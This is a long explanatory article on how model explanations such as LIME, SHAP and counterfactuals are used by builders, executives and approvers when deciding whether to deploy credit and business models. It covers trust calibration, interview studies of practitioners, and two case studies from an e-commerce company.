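# Model explanations and the decision to deploy: how builders and business stakeholders use them, and whether they calibrate trust

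## What are model explanations, and who relies on them before a launch?

A model explanation is information meant to show why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Such models learn patterns from past data, and the more accurate ones often combine their inputs in ways too complicated for anyone to follow by reading the calculation. Accuracy tests show how often a model errs but don't explain its outputs, so many organisations also use explanations when deciding whether to deploy a model.

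Suppose a lender scores loan applications with an old, simple formula and is considering replacing it with a model, trained on past loans, that estimates the probability that an applicant will default. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, built several models of this sort from a public set of home-equity credit records. A neural network, which has a very large number of adjustable parameters, classified 74.75% of borrowers correctly, compared with 70–72% for one or two plain logical rules. The lender similarly has to choose between a few more points of accuracy and a model its staff can read.

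### Who decides what

| Role at the lender | What this person must decide | What an explanation could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder, who designs, trains, tests or integrates the model | Whether the model works well enough to propose | Finding errors in the data or in the patterns learned |
| Executive | Whether to launch, restrict or reject the model | Judging whether its overall behaviour is reasonable |
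| Product manager | Where the score enters the application process, and which cases go to a person | Checking that the model fits its business purpose |
| Domain expert, such as a senior underwriter | Whether the learned patterns make sense in lending | Comparing the model's main factors with experience |
| Auditor or model-risk analyst | Whether the model is robust and lawful | Probing unusual cases and the reasons for refusals |
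| End user: a loan officer, or an applicant | Whether to accept one score; whether to contest a refusal or change something | Understanding a single decision |

The approver is the person or committee with authority to launch, restrict or reject the model. At a bank, this role may involve more than one executive. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes model-risk analysts who challenge a model and approve it for deployment, and business owners who consider whether it fits the bank's strategy.

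One explanation will rarely serve all of these people. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM, describes a bank much like this one. The loan officer wants to check a recommendation on one application, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. The bank executive cares less about either case and wants assurance that the model generally relies on sound factors. People also need explanations at different times. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a demonstration in which the data scientist must make sure the model works before deployment, while the loan officer makes the final judgement on applications once it is running.

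### Kinds of explanation

The most direct explanation is a model simple enough to read. In logistic regression, a standard formula in credit scoring, each input has a fixed weight. Multiplying that weight by the input's value gives its exact contribution, and the score is the sum of these contributions and a constant. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub. On a common credit-industry measure, scaled from 0 to 100, of how well scores separate defaulters from other borrowers, logistic regression reached about 29 and XGBoost 40. How much performance a readable model gives up varies with the data and the measure, so a lender has to test this on its own loans.

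If the lender prefers the complex model, it needs post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model is trained. The most common form is the feature attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME, a widely used attribution method, creates many altered copies of one applicant's record, gets the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to those scores. When Davis and colleagues applied a modified LIME to their neural network, the weighted sum and the network classified 1,935 of 1,973 test cases the same way. In the other 38, the explanation described a decision the network had not made.

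A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. This suggests something applicants can do, which makes it useful to them but also easy to read too much into. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank advises her to reach $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also succeed and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. The counterfactual guarantees neither, because a complex model can approve one combination of values and refuse a very similar one. The paper proposes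 attaching a card to the explanation, on which the lender must state the range of changes over which the advice stays valid.

Similar past cases can also help explain a prediction. A loan officer reviewing an approval can look at earlier borrowers with comparable records and see whether they repaid their loans. Deciding which borrowers are similar is difficult, because two applicants may match on a dozen details that the model barely uses. Davis and colleagues therefore matched borrowers on their feature attributions instead of their raw data, which reduced the effect of those details on the match.

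Written rationales give reasons in sentences. Arya and colleagues include a method that learns from explanations past loan officers wrote and gives a reason in the same vocabulary with each decision. Large language models can write such rationales for any credit model, and Geng and colleagues tested whether they can first identify the features that mattered. Given a reference ranking to copy, three language models made one mistake in 3,000 outputs. When asked to name the four most important features without the ranking or any worked examples, they matched on average between 6% and 23% of the reference four. Picking four of the 24 features at random would match about 17%. Newer language models have since overtaken all three, but the prompt included only the applicant's details, the loan's outcome and the predicted risk. Without information about the credit model's internal workings, even a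 newer model could only guess from general knowledge of lending.

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole. Jung and Bracke (2019), on a Bank of England staff blog, argue that the kind needed depends on who is asking. A customer wants to know why her own mortgage rate is high, while a manager wants to know how the credit model works and how it differs from the older one. To answer the manager's question for a model of mortgage default estimated on 6 million UK mortgages, they averaged the drivers behind thousands of individual predictions. The complex model and a simple one had very similar main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the interest rate.

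An executive could find that reassuring, but averages hide a lot. The underlying working paper, *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), reports that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans. In the neural network that Davis and colleagues trained, for example, the most important feature was the number of months since the borrower last applied for new credit. Low and high values reduced the predicted risk, while middling values raised it. A chart of average importance ranks that feature first but doesn't show this pattern.

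A global explanation can also come from a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first, as Arya and colleagues recommend for their bank executive. Neither approach shows what the model will do in conditions absent from its data. Jung and Bracke ask what happens at an interest rate of 10%, outside the range they plotted. A linear model would continue along its fitted line, but the machine-learning model has no such line, so the lender has to test it.

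### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible if it seems reasonable to the person reading it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that either can occur without the other. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning, in which case an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

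At the lender, suppose the model relies heavily on postcode, but the written rationale cites unstable income. The underwriter accepts this because unstable income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, and the launch goes ahead. A faithful explanation would have looked odd but been far more useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent, persuasive explanations from language models can obscure this kind of accidental correlation. Checking for it is hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. One such proxy is the agreement between LIME and the neural network, which shows that the two reach the same answers, though they might do so for different reasons.

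Plausible explanations also help a model win acceptance before launch. In *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021) draw on projects at the European Central Bank, though the views are their own and not the bank's. In their experience, trust increases a great deal when the model's criteria partly reflect what the business experts already know. This is sound advice for winning acceptance, but an explanation that merely repeated the experts' expectations would work equally well.

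### A Shapley value worked by hand

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, rests on an idea from game theory called the Shapley value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To divide the profit, one asks how much each employee adds to every possible group of colleagues and takes a weighted average. In a model the features take the place of the employees, and the prediction takes the place of the profit. In the notation of Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, feature i receives

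φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where N is the number of features, the sum runs over every order in which they could become known, S is the set known before i, and v(S) is the prediction given only that set.

Suppose the lender's model uses two features, late payments and income. For one applicant it predicts a default risk of 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.30 with late payments alone, 0.16 with income alone, and 0.40 with both.

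| Order in which the features become known | Added by late payments | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, then income | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Income, then late payments | 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The two values sum to 0.30, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.40. On their own, the features would add only 0.20 and 0.06. The other 0.04 comes from combining them, and the method splits it evenly between the two values and doesn't report it separately. With 24 features there are almost 17 million sets of features to evaluate, so software usually relies on estimates or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

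"Not known" also needs a definition, because a model requires a value for every input. The software may substitute a fixed baseline or average over values from other applicants, and this choice affects the scores. Chen and colleagues take one linear model and code the sex of the same man first as 1 and then as 0. With a baseline of zero for every input, sex scores −10 under the first coding and zero under the second, although the predictions are identical. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variants differ so much that the well-known proof that the method is unique loses its meaning.

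Duplicate information also changes the scores. Suppose the lender's data include a count of reminder letters that always rises and falls with late payments. Under the version of the method that accounts for such correlations, the formulas in Kumar and colleagues give scores of about 0.107 to late payments, 0.107 to the letters and 0.087 to income. The predictions are unchanged, but late payments, which had nearly three times the score of income, now have only about 1.2 times its score.

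The calculation behind the 0.22 changes only the numbers that enter the model, as Chen and colleagues stress, and nothing in the applicant's life. The 0.22 therefore does not mean that late payments cause default, or that clearing the arrears would cut this applicant's risk by 22 percentage points. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) shows that even a consequence of the outcome can receive a positive score. Nor do the values establish that the prediction is accurate, since they would still add up if the applicant's true risk were 0.05. They also describe only this applicant. Günther and colleagues cite a mathematical result that local attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, so in a complex model the same late payments could count quite differently for another applicant.

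### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether explanations lead people to depend on a model to the right degree depends on both their attitudes and their actions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model, an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the model's output, which an observer can record. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said AI systems were weak at mathematics and tended to make things up, but used them anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. A loan officer with forty files to clear might do much the same.

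Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, such as approving a loan because the model scored its risk too low. Under-reliance means rejecting the model's output when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. High average trust is not evidence of calibration. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) adds that trust and reliability must be compared under the conditions users actually face.

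*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition from research on industrial automation, in which trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an officer trusts a good model because its charts look professional, that trust isn't calibrated, since the officer would trust a bad model with similar charts. Experimenters therefore vary how trustworthy the system is and check whether reliance changes with it. Good results alone can be misleading because, as Raees and Papangelis note, someone who accepts every recommendation from a highly accurate model will do well without ever distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

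### An approver's trust and a user's trust

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) assigns these two kinds of trust to different people. High-level decision-makers need to trust the whole model enough to adopt it, while "action-takers", such as social workers or health workers, need to know whether to follow the model in the case before them.

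In one of their hypothetical examples, 5% of homes contain lead hazards, and 30% of the homes a model flags turn out to have them. The model is then six times as effective as random inspection, but wrong about 70% of the homes it flags. A city official has good reason to adopt it, even though an inspector has good reason to doubt any single flag. An explanation helps the inspector only if it makes correct flags easier to distinguish from false ones.

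The official's needs are closer to those that Mougan and colleagues list for managers. Managers need an aggregate view rather than an understanding of individual decisions. That view should cover the gains in efficiency and effectiveness, preferably in numbers, along with the probability of errors and the damage they could do to operations, competitive position or reputation. Managers may also want to know that explanations of single decisions exist for the staff who depend on them. Mougan and colleagues suspect that translating explanations into these terms is among the hardest problems in the field. The difficulty is that feature attributions do not yield an error rate, which has to come from testing.

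*Why Should I Trust You?* proposes that the approver judge a model by examining a chosen set of representative predictions, each with its explanation. This would be quicker for the lender's committee than reading thousands of files, and more concrete than a chart of averages. The method works only if the sample includes the kinds of application on which the model goes wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who surveyed the methods available in 2020, knew of no well-designed user trial in which explanations had helped regulators or decision-makers place adequate trust in a model.

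## What do companies use explanations for?

Companies mostly use explanations internally, and customers rarely see them. The people who build a model use explanations to check it before launch and to persuade colleagues that it is sound. This evidence comes almost entirely from interviews, mostly with people who build models rather than approve them.

### Who received explanations in 2020

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They knew of no earlier study of how organisations with working models used explanations. About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a start-up selling such tools, led these interviews, so the data scientists may have exaggerated their needs to a possible supplier.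 The other thirty or so interviewees, from roughly twenty organisations, described how they already used explanations.

The data scientists without tools mostly wanted help with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One wondered whether 5 features might work as well as 60. Several also wanted a warning when live data drifted from the training data, and one organisation wanted to know whether the model relied on the drifting features. In finance, data scientists also had to get each model past internal risk and legal reviewers.

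Bhatt and colleagues published a selection of the uses that the second group described:

| Field | What the model does | Explanation | Who receives it | How the organisation judges the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Whether the scores add up to the prediction |
| Insurance | Assesses risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Whether the scores add up to the prediction |
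| Content moderation | Flags malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Whether the scores add up to the prediction |
| Finance | Distributes cash | Feature attribution | Engineers | How much it shifts when the input changes slightly |
| Facial recognition | Detects smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness to the model |
| Content moderation | Labels posts as positive or negative | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of the change needed to flip the output |
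| Healthcare | Flags errors in applications to Medicare, a US public health insurance scheme | Counterfactual | Engineers | Distance between the original and the changed input |
| Content moderation | Detects objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of that change |

Engineers receive the explanation in five of the eight cases, while customers, executives and product managers never do. Across all the interviews, engineers and data scientists were also the main consumers of explanations, which they used to audit models before deployment. No interviewee reported deploying a global explanation, although a manager approving a model would need that kind most. The criteria in the last column are all mathematical, so an organisation could meet every one of them without knowing whether its loan officers made better decisions.

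One organisation in the study, which helps financial institutions with credit-risk models, did make explanations part of its launch process. Its data scientists train a model to the accuracy they want, and its risk analysts run stress tests. Before launch, the analysts also review Shapley values to see whether the model relies on the features a person would use for the same task. This review could catch a model that depends on something absurd, but it could also penalise a model that uses a real pattern unknown to the analysts, and pass one that uses familiar features badly. The organisation preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's results did not fit human intuition, a criterion that tests whether explanations are plausible rather than whether they are faithful to the model.

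Another organisation, which analyses video of drivers' faces, found a fault that could easily have gone unnoticed in accuracy figures. Its model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers saw this on heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. But averaging heatmaps across videos produces nothing meaningful, so they could not check 100 million frames this way or show how often the fault occurred.

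### Why customers did not see them

Many of the organisations wanted to show explanations to end users but had not managed to. Bhatt and colleagues found several reasons, including that the explanations often disagreed with domain experts, whose judgement the organisations treated as the standard for a good explanation. Some of the disagreement arose because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. An engineer can investigate such a result, but a customer would only see a strange reason for a refusal. Some organisations therefore had an expert check each explanation before anyone else saw it.

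Companies also faced technical obstacles. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and often picked out extreme cases that influenced everyone's premium without resembling any of the customers. Counterfactuals, which show the nearest change that would alter a decision, were easier to understand, but that change might be impossible in real life. Three organisations also raised privacy concerns, because explanations can reveal information about the model or its training data.

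More basically, organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. Bhatt and colleagues recommend asking the intended recipients what they would need to know to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and what they would do with that information. For an approver, the second question is harder. If no explanation would lead the approver to restrict or reject the model, the explanation does not affect the decision.

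### From first meeting to live system

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) traces the use of explanations through the life of a project, based on interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields including banking, healthcare and social media. It distinguishes three roles. Builders design and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in the model. They know the field, the business or the law, but not necessarily machine learning. Consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, use the model's outputs. One person can hold several roles.

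The work of explaining a model begins before the model exists. A data scientist in finance described asking business stakeholders what they thought drove the outcome, then going through the available data with them. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a "white paper" together, explaining what each feature means and why using it is lawful. A data engineer at a large bank said that designing features with the compliance team made it easier to win that team's trust later. A white paper of this kind covers the model's inputs, but the builders still have to find out how the trained model uses them.

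During validation, builders study individual cases and important features, and compare rival models. They work with domain experts to collect cases where the right behaviour is clear, and they search for unusual ones. One consultant found that the most important features were usually unsurprising, but that a business might learn something it could act on from the fifth or sixth. Comparing models was among the most common tasks, but there was no established method for it. This is a serious gap for approvers, who often have to choose between a new model and the one already in use.

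Many builders had tried LIME and SHAP and felt uneasy about them. The data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the features he used and with the seed, the number that starts the software's random sampling. SHAP gave him consistent results, though he would not say that this was good enough. Volatility matters when a builder wants approval, because the builder can keep rerunning the software until a chart looks convincing. A stable method prevents this but can still be consistently wrong about the model.

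After launch, much of the work is tracing faults, which may lie in the data supply or surrounding software rather than the model. Users also ask for reasons at this stage. At banks, sales representatives were often keener than customers to know why the model had declined a loan, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals. In healthcare, a data scientist learned that a list of the ten most important features didn't help doctors, who wanted to see the five things they always looked at. It took several discussions to settle what to display. The result was easier to use, but it gave doctors less chance to see when the model relied on something else.

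Some companies built models mainly for the explanations. A data scientist at a social media company modelled which users would return, but cared less about the predictions than about the factors associated with returning. A product manager could use those factors to decide which functions to improve. However, the factors are only correlated with returning. Loyal users may simply use more functions, in which case promoting those functions would not make other users loyal.

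### Persuading colleagues

Nearly everyone Hong and colleagues interviewed mentioned the need to gain trust in a model. For many, convincing other people mattered more than convincing themselves. Doubts about the model, or about modelling in general, could stop a project, so builders used explanations to show that their work had value.

The data scientist who distrusted LIME gave the fullest account. He gave the legal, compliance and fair-lending staff plots and information they could take "up the chain". As he earned their trust, his team got more freedom to choose models, with less monitoring required. An approver at the top of such a chain hears the explanation from colleagues who did not build the model, after several people have selected and simplified it.

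This kind of trust can be reasonable, because a committee cannot recheck everything and a team that has been open about its models' weaknesses deserves more trust than one that hasn't. Another interviewee found that colleagues accepted a model's limitations more readily once they trusted it. But trust earned with one model may carry over to a much worse one, just as the monitoring that would reveal the problem is reduced.

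A few interviewees went further and implied that including an explanation could reassure people as a signal of "due diligence", whether or not it explained any particular decision. Such a signal is informative only if it is harder for careless teams to send than for careful ones. Free software produces attribution charts in minutes, so an approver can learn little from a chart alone about how thoroughly the team tested its model. A user-experience researcher in the study worried that when enough colleagues rush ahead and declare that the AI can be trusted, people tend to agree and build on top of it.

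The head of machine learning at an internet company gave her colleagues a stronger assurance. Her team restricted models so that certain inputs could push the score in only one direction. In her example, a higher grade average could never count against an applicant. The restriction applies to every case, including ones nobody has examined, whereas a chart describes only the predictions used to make it. The restriction covers only the property the team specified, but a non-specialist can understand it and an engineer can verify it.

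### What later studies found

Later researchers interviewed different kinds of people in different countries, so their findings can't be read as a trend. The most consistent finding is that builders still struggle to explain models to people outside their field. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten of the practitioners found it hard to communicate with non-technical stakeholders. In interviews for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), four of 42 practitioners reported the same difficulty with users or business stakeholders, and only one used explanation techniques in production to increase trust.

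The tools have also changed little. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked with models that process text, ten in industry and five at universities. The interviewees used SHAP and LIME most, and all had used at least one of the two. Eleven said their methods did not meet their needs.

The stated purpose looks somewhat different from debugging, which dominated in 2020. Thirteen of those 15 people gave reasons that Dhaini and colleagues class at least partly as justification, such as winning users' trust or complying with the law. A data scientist at an AI consultancy wanted explanations to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations" and reassure clients. Seven of the 15 treated explainability as a main requirement of their projects, and another five treated it as an additional feature. People who work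 on text may have had these aims in 2020 too, since Hong and colleagues had already found that persuasion was a priority.

More builders also say they explain models to people outside the technical team. Seven of the 14 practitioners in the study by Habiba and colleagues named end users as their audience, and at least one of them counted business teams and regulators as end users. Five of those seven had no standard way of explaining models to this audience. Some domain experts also use explanations. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy, including 14 who were both doctors and researchers, and all 26 had used methods such as LIME or SHAP. However, the researchers had sought out people who regularly used explanations, so the interviews don't show how common such use is among doctors.

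Security has become a more prominent reason to withhold explanations. Nine of the 14 practitioners told Habiba and colleagues that explanations had to be weighed against security or privacy. One cited car-insurance fraud, where telling a claimant exactly why a claim looked fraudulent could teach others how to avoid detection. An insurer therefore has good reason to give its investigators fuller explanations than it gives its customers.

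In the most recent check, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods. Only six worked in industry, so the results reflect researchers more than companies. Twenty-one had produced explanations for machine-learning specialists, 17 for domain experts and ten for non-experts; some chose more than one audience. Enhancing trust was a goal for 20 and debugging for 18, while only three mentioned regulatory compliance.

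Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them. Yet 26 of their own 34 respondents said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately. This isn't necessarily at odds with the low satisfaction that Dhaini and colleagues found, since a tool can help and still fall short of what its user needs. Satisfied users may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The way respondents checked their explanations is more worrying. Fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, which was the most common method. Eight did not check correctness at all, and five of those assumed that the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Neither group would catch an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful to the model.

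### Translating charts for a business team

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. One described the launch of a model his team at a bank had built to select customers for credit-card offers. It used unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. He showed SHAP plots to the business team, whose members were used to the fixed weights of a regression. "The business would not understand it," he recalled. So he sorted the features by hand according to whether their relationship with the prediction was linear, inverse or complex.

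The bank went ahead, and by his account the model expanded its credit-card base by 40% and brought in about $5 million in transactions. Those figures measure the model's success, but they don't show whether the explanation affected the decision. The translation also removed detail where the business team most needed it. For example, it would have reduced the feature that raised risk only at middle values in Davis and colleagues' network to "complex".

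Evite and colleagues contrast his experience with a 2025 experiment by Sabharwal and colleagues, in which SHAP explanations increased finance managers' trust. Both could be true, because people can find a chart reassuring without being able to read it.

Some companies now use a language model to translate explanations into plain language. A manager at an AI vendor told Evite and colleagues that his firm used one to put Shapley values into words people could follow. An executive at another vendor warned that the resulting text might have little to do with the actual input, and said that someone had to keep checking it by hand. This use of language models is the clearest change in practice since 2020. It addresses the complaint that nobody outside the technical team can read the charts, but it adds a second step at which the explanation can become unfaithful to the model.

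### How much is known about executives and product managers

Very little of this evidence comes from the people who approve models. Bhatt and colleagues report that executives considered explainability necessary for meeting their organisations' AI principles, and that it sometimes became a checkbox. But the supporting remark, that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", came from a research scientist. Similarly, a data scientist told Habiba and colleagues that "the business leader has to approve the decision".

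| Study | Participants | Executives and product managers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | About 50 | About ten executives |
| Hong and colleagues | 22 | Two product managers; also a chief executive and two chief technology officers, classed by their technical roles |
| Habiba and colleagues | 14 | None |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 | None |
| Evite and colleagues | 20 | Six people in leadership and strategy, two of them at banks |
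| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 | Job titles not reported |

The six leaders in the finance study are the best recent source. Evite and colleagues asked all 20 participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, but used the rankings to start a discussion and did not analyse them statistically. Participants generally required a system to be accurate and compliant before they considered anything else. Ease of understanding then influenced whether people adopted it. A leader at one bank said that a client who received an inaccurate answer would never use the tool again, and that the benefits had to justify a large investment.

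Leaders in finance may value explanations more than their third-place ranking suggests. Compliance at a bank already includes explaining models to supervisors and internal reviewers, so a leader who ranks compliance first may also be asking for explanations. One manager said that explainability was mostly for the regulator. If that view is common, banks produce many explanations to show that they can, and the executive who approves the launch may never study one.

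Surveys of executives offer larger numbers but weaker evidence. Dataiku (2026) sponsored a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers at large companies. Of these, 85% said that gaps in explainability had delayed AI projects or kept them from reaching production, and 92% had at least once had to defend AI outcomes they could not fully explain. Dataiku sells software for building and governing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and its article on them does not give the wording of the questions or say how respondents were recruited. The article also defines explainability broadly enough to include who approved a decision and what safeguards applied, so a project held up by missing records would count towards the 85% even if everyone understood the model. The survey suggests that executives worry about having to defend AI systems, but it is not evidence that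 feature attributions would settle their doubts.

The interviews have a different weakness because they record what people say they do. Builders who found participants for these studies through colleagues and professional networks are likely to know others who take explanations seriously, and few people volunteer that they approved a model without reading the material. Evite and colleagues point out that abandoned projects and unreported compliance problems may be missing from their account. The studies cover product managers least. Hong and colleagues interviewed two, who worked on software for visualising explanations and on credit scoring, and this is too narrow a base for conclusions about how product managers decide where a model should be used. To find out whether an explanation changed a launch decision, a researcher would have to be present while people argued about it, as one ethnographer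 was in a study of two corporate projects.

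## How do explanations influence the decision to approve a model?

An explanation can help a model with disappointing test results win approval, and the lack of one can stop a model before anyone tries it. The most detailed account of such decisions comes from Samir Passi, who spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company while openly studying the people there. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) use this fieldwork and more than 50 interviews to describe two projects. They call the company DeepNetwork and use pseudonyms for its staff and subsidiaries.

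### A feature list wins a pilot

The first project was for DeltaTribe, a subsidiary that sells online customer-management services to businesses such as dental and veterinary practices. It wanted to know which customers were likely to cancel, or "churn". Two data scientists, David and Max, each built a model. David's used two years of monthly records of the services each customer had enabled, and Max's used daily records of what customers did on the platform. The team reported an "accuracy" of about 20% for David's model and 30% for Max's. The paper defines this as the share of flagged customers who later canceled, which is usually called precision.

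Whether a precision of 30% is good depends on how many customers cancel overall, just as the value of the lead-hazard model depended on how many homes had hazards. Passi and Jackson don't give the actual cancellation rate. DeltaTribe's chief technology officer, Jasper, used the example of 500 potential cancellations among the 2,700 customers the company contacted each month, which is about 19%. If that was roughly right, using Max's model to choose whom to call would have found about 60% more cancellations per call than choosing at random.

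Nobody in the account makes this comparison. Parth, a business analyst, had hoped for 80% or 90% and said the real figure "shattered" his expectations. The data scientists replied that churn is very hard to predict and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They stopped labelling customers as likely or unlikely to cancel and ranked them by probability instead. Martin, the director of data science, said this would "deemphasize the 30%".

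The team then presented the results to Parth and a second analyst, Charles, along with a list of the features the models weighted most heavily. These included whether a customer had enabled email and voice services, and how much the customer used the platform. Martin asked whether the results matched their intuition. Charles said "Definitely!" because DeltaTribe already focused on these features. Within minutes, both analysts called the results useful. Performance figures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at individual customers' accounts. The analysts agreed to run a pilot to see whether the predictions reduced churn, but the paper doesn't report the outcome.

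The list also didn't show which errors the model was tuned to avoid, and this mattered to the business. Jasper wanted a model that caught nearly every customer who was about to leave, even if staff also called many who weren't. The data scientists had instead tuned their models to avoid flagging healthy customers. These aims conflict, because a model that flags fewer healthy customers will usually miss more of those who leave. A model tuned either way could have the same feature list, so the analysts could agree with every item on it and still get a model that missed too many of the customers Jasper wanted to catch.

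### Explaining away the surprises

Parth noticed that a feature DeltaTribe considered important was missing from the top ten. Daniel, the project manager, said the feature's importance might have fallen over time if the business already acted on it. He also reminded the analysts that models use complicated mathematics to find things people may not know.

Daniel could have been right. If staff call every customer whose usage drops, and the calls work, falling usage will no longer predict cancellation. David could have checked this with his 24 monthly datasets. If Daniel was right, the feature's importance should have been high before the business began acting on it and lower afterwards. Passi and Jackson describe no such check. The feature might also have shared its score with a closely related one, as late payments did with reminder letters in the earlier Shapley example, or the data might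 have contained an error.

Once the analysts accepted Daniel's argument, the list of features could no longer count against the model. They took familiar features as evidence that the model captured how the business worked, and unfamiliar or missing ones as evidence that it had found something new or that the business had already succeeded. The model would pass whatever the list contained, so the list could not help them judge whether the model was sound.

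In another project at DeepNetwork, however, business staff rejected a model because its results completely matched existing knowledge and so provided "no new information". This is a reasonable complaint about the model's value, but a model that relies on familiar factors can still rank customers better than staff can. Jasper was more careful than either group. He would accept a surprising result if he understood the main factors and how the data scientists had weighed them, and he wanted to follow the process that had produced it. Examining the process takes longer than reading a chart, but it can show an approver what the team tested and what it left out.

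### AutoServe refuses a neural network

The second project was for AutoServe, a subsidiary that sells leads to car dealers and lenders. A lead is information about someone with poor credit, or a short credit history, who wants a car loan. AutoServe wanted to predict which leads would get financing. Its analysts believed that people with credit scores above 500 were very likely to be approved, so the data scientists set out to predict whether a lead's score was above 500 instead.

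Only about 100,000 of the roughly one million leads came with credit-score data, which was given as ranges that differed between suppliers. Many leads were in the range 476 to 525, so Max couldn't tell which side of the 500 threshold they were on. Each of his attempts to deal with these leads made the results worse. He eventually deleted all the leads in this range and reported an "accuracy" of 76% for a neural network. This figure was again precision, meaning that 76% of the leads the model put above 500 were actually above it.

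That figure probably overstated how well the model would perform in practice. Most new leads would arrive without a credit score, so AutoServe could not remove the borderline cases before using the model. The model also predicted a credit score rather than whether a dealer would finance the car.

AutoServe's staff raised different objections. Bart, a project manager there, recalled a PowerPoint presentation with some numbers and the name of a technique. Max tried to explain how neural networks operate, but the formulas overwhelmed his audience, who wanted to know why the model made particular decisions. Max thought this was "not that important". Martin admitted that he couldn't say why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He proposed "implicit trust" in the model followed by "explicit verification" in a pilot, and said he would be happy to call the project a failure if the pilot went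 badly. The business team rejected this proposal, and Max went back to work on the model.

The explanation may be why a model with 30% precision got a pilot and one with 76% didn't, but this was not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks, with different rates of the outcome being predicted, and Max had removed the hardest cases from the second task. The models also went to different business teams, and AutoServe's staff had a second reason to refuse. As Bart said, "We didn't like the numbers." The cases suggest that explanations can sway an approval, but they don't establish how often or by how much.

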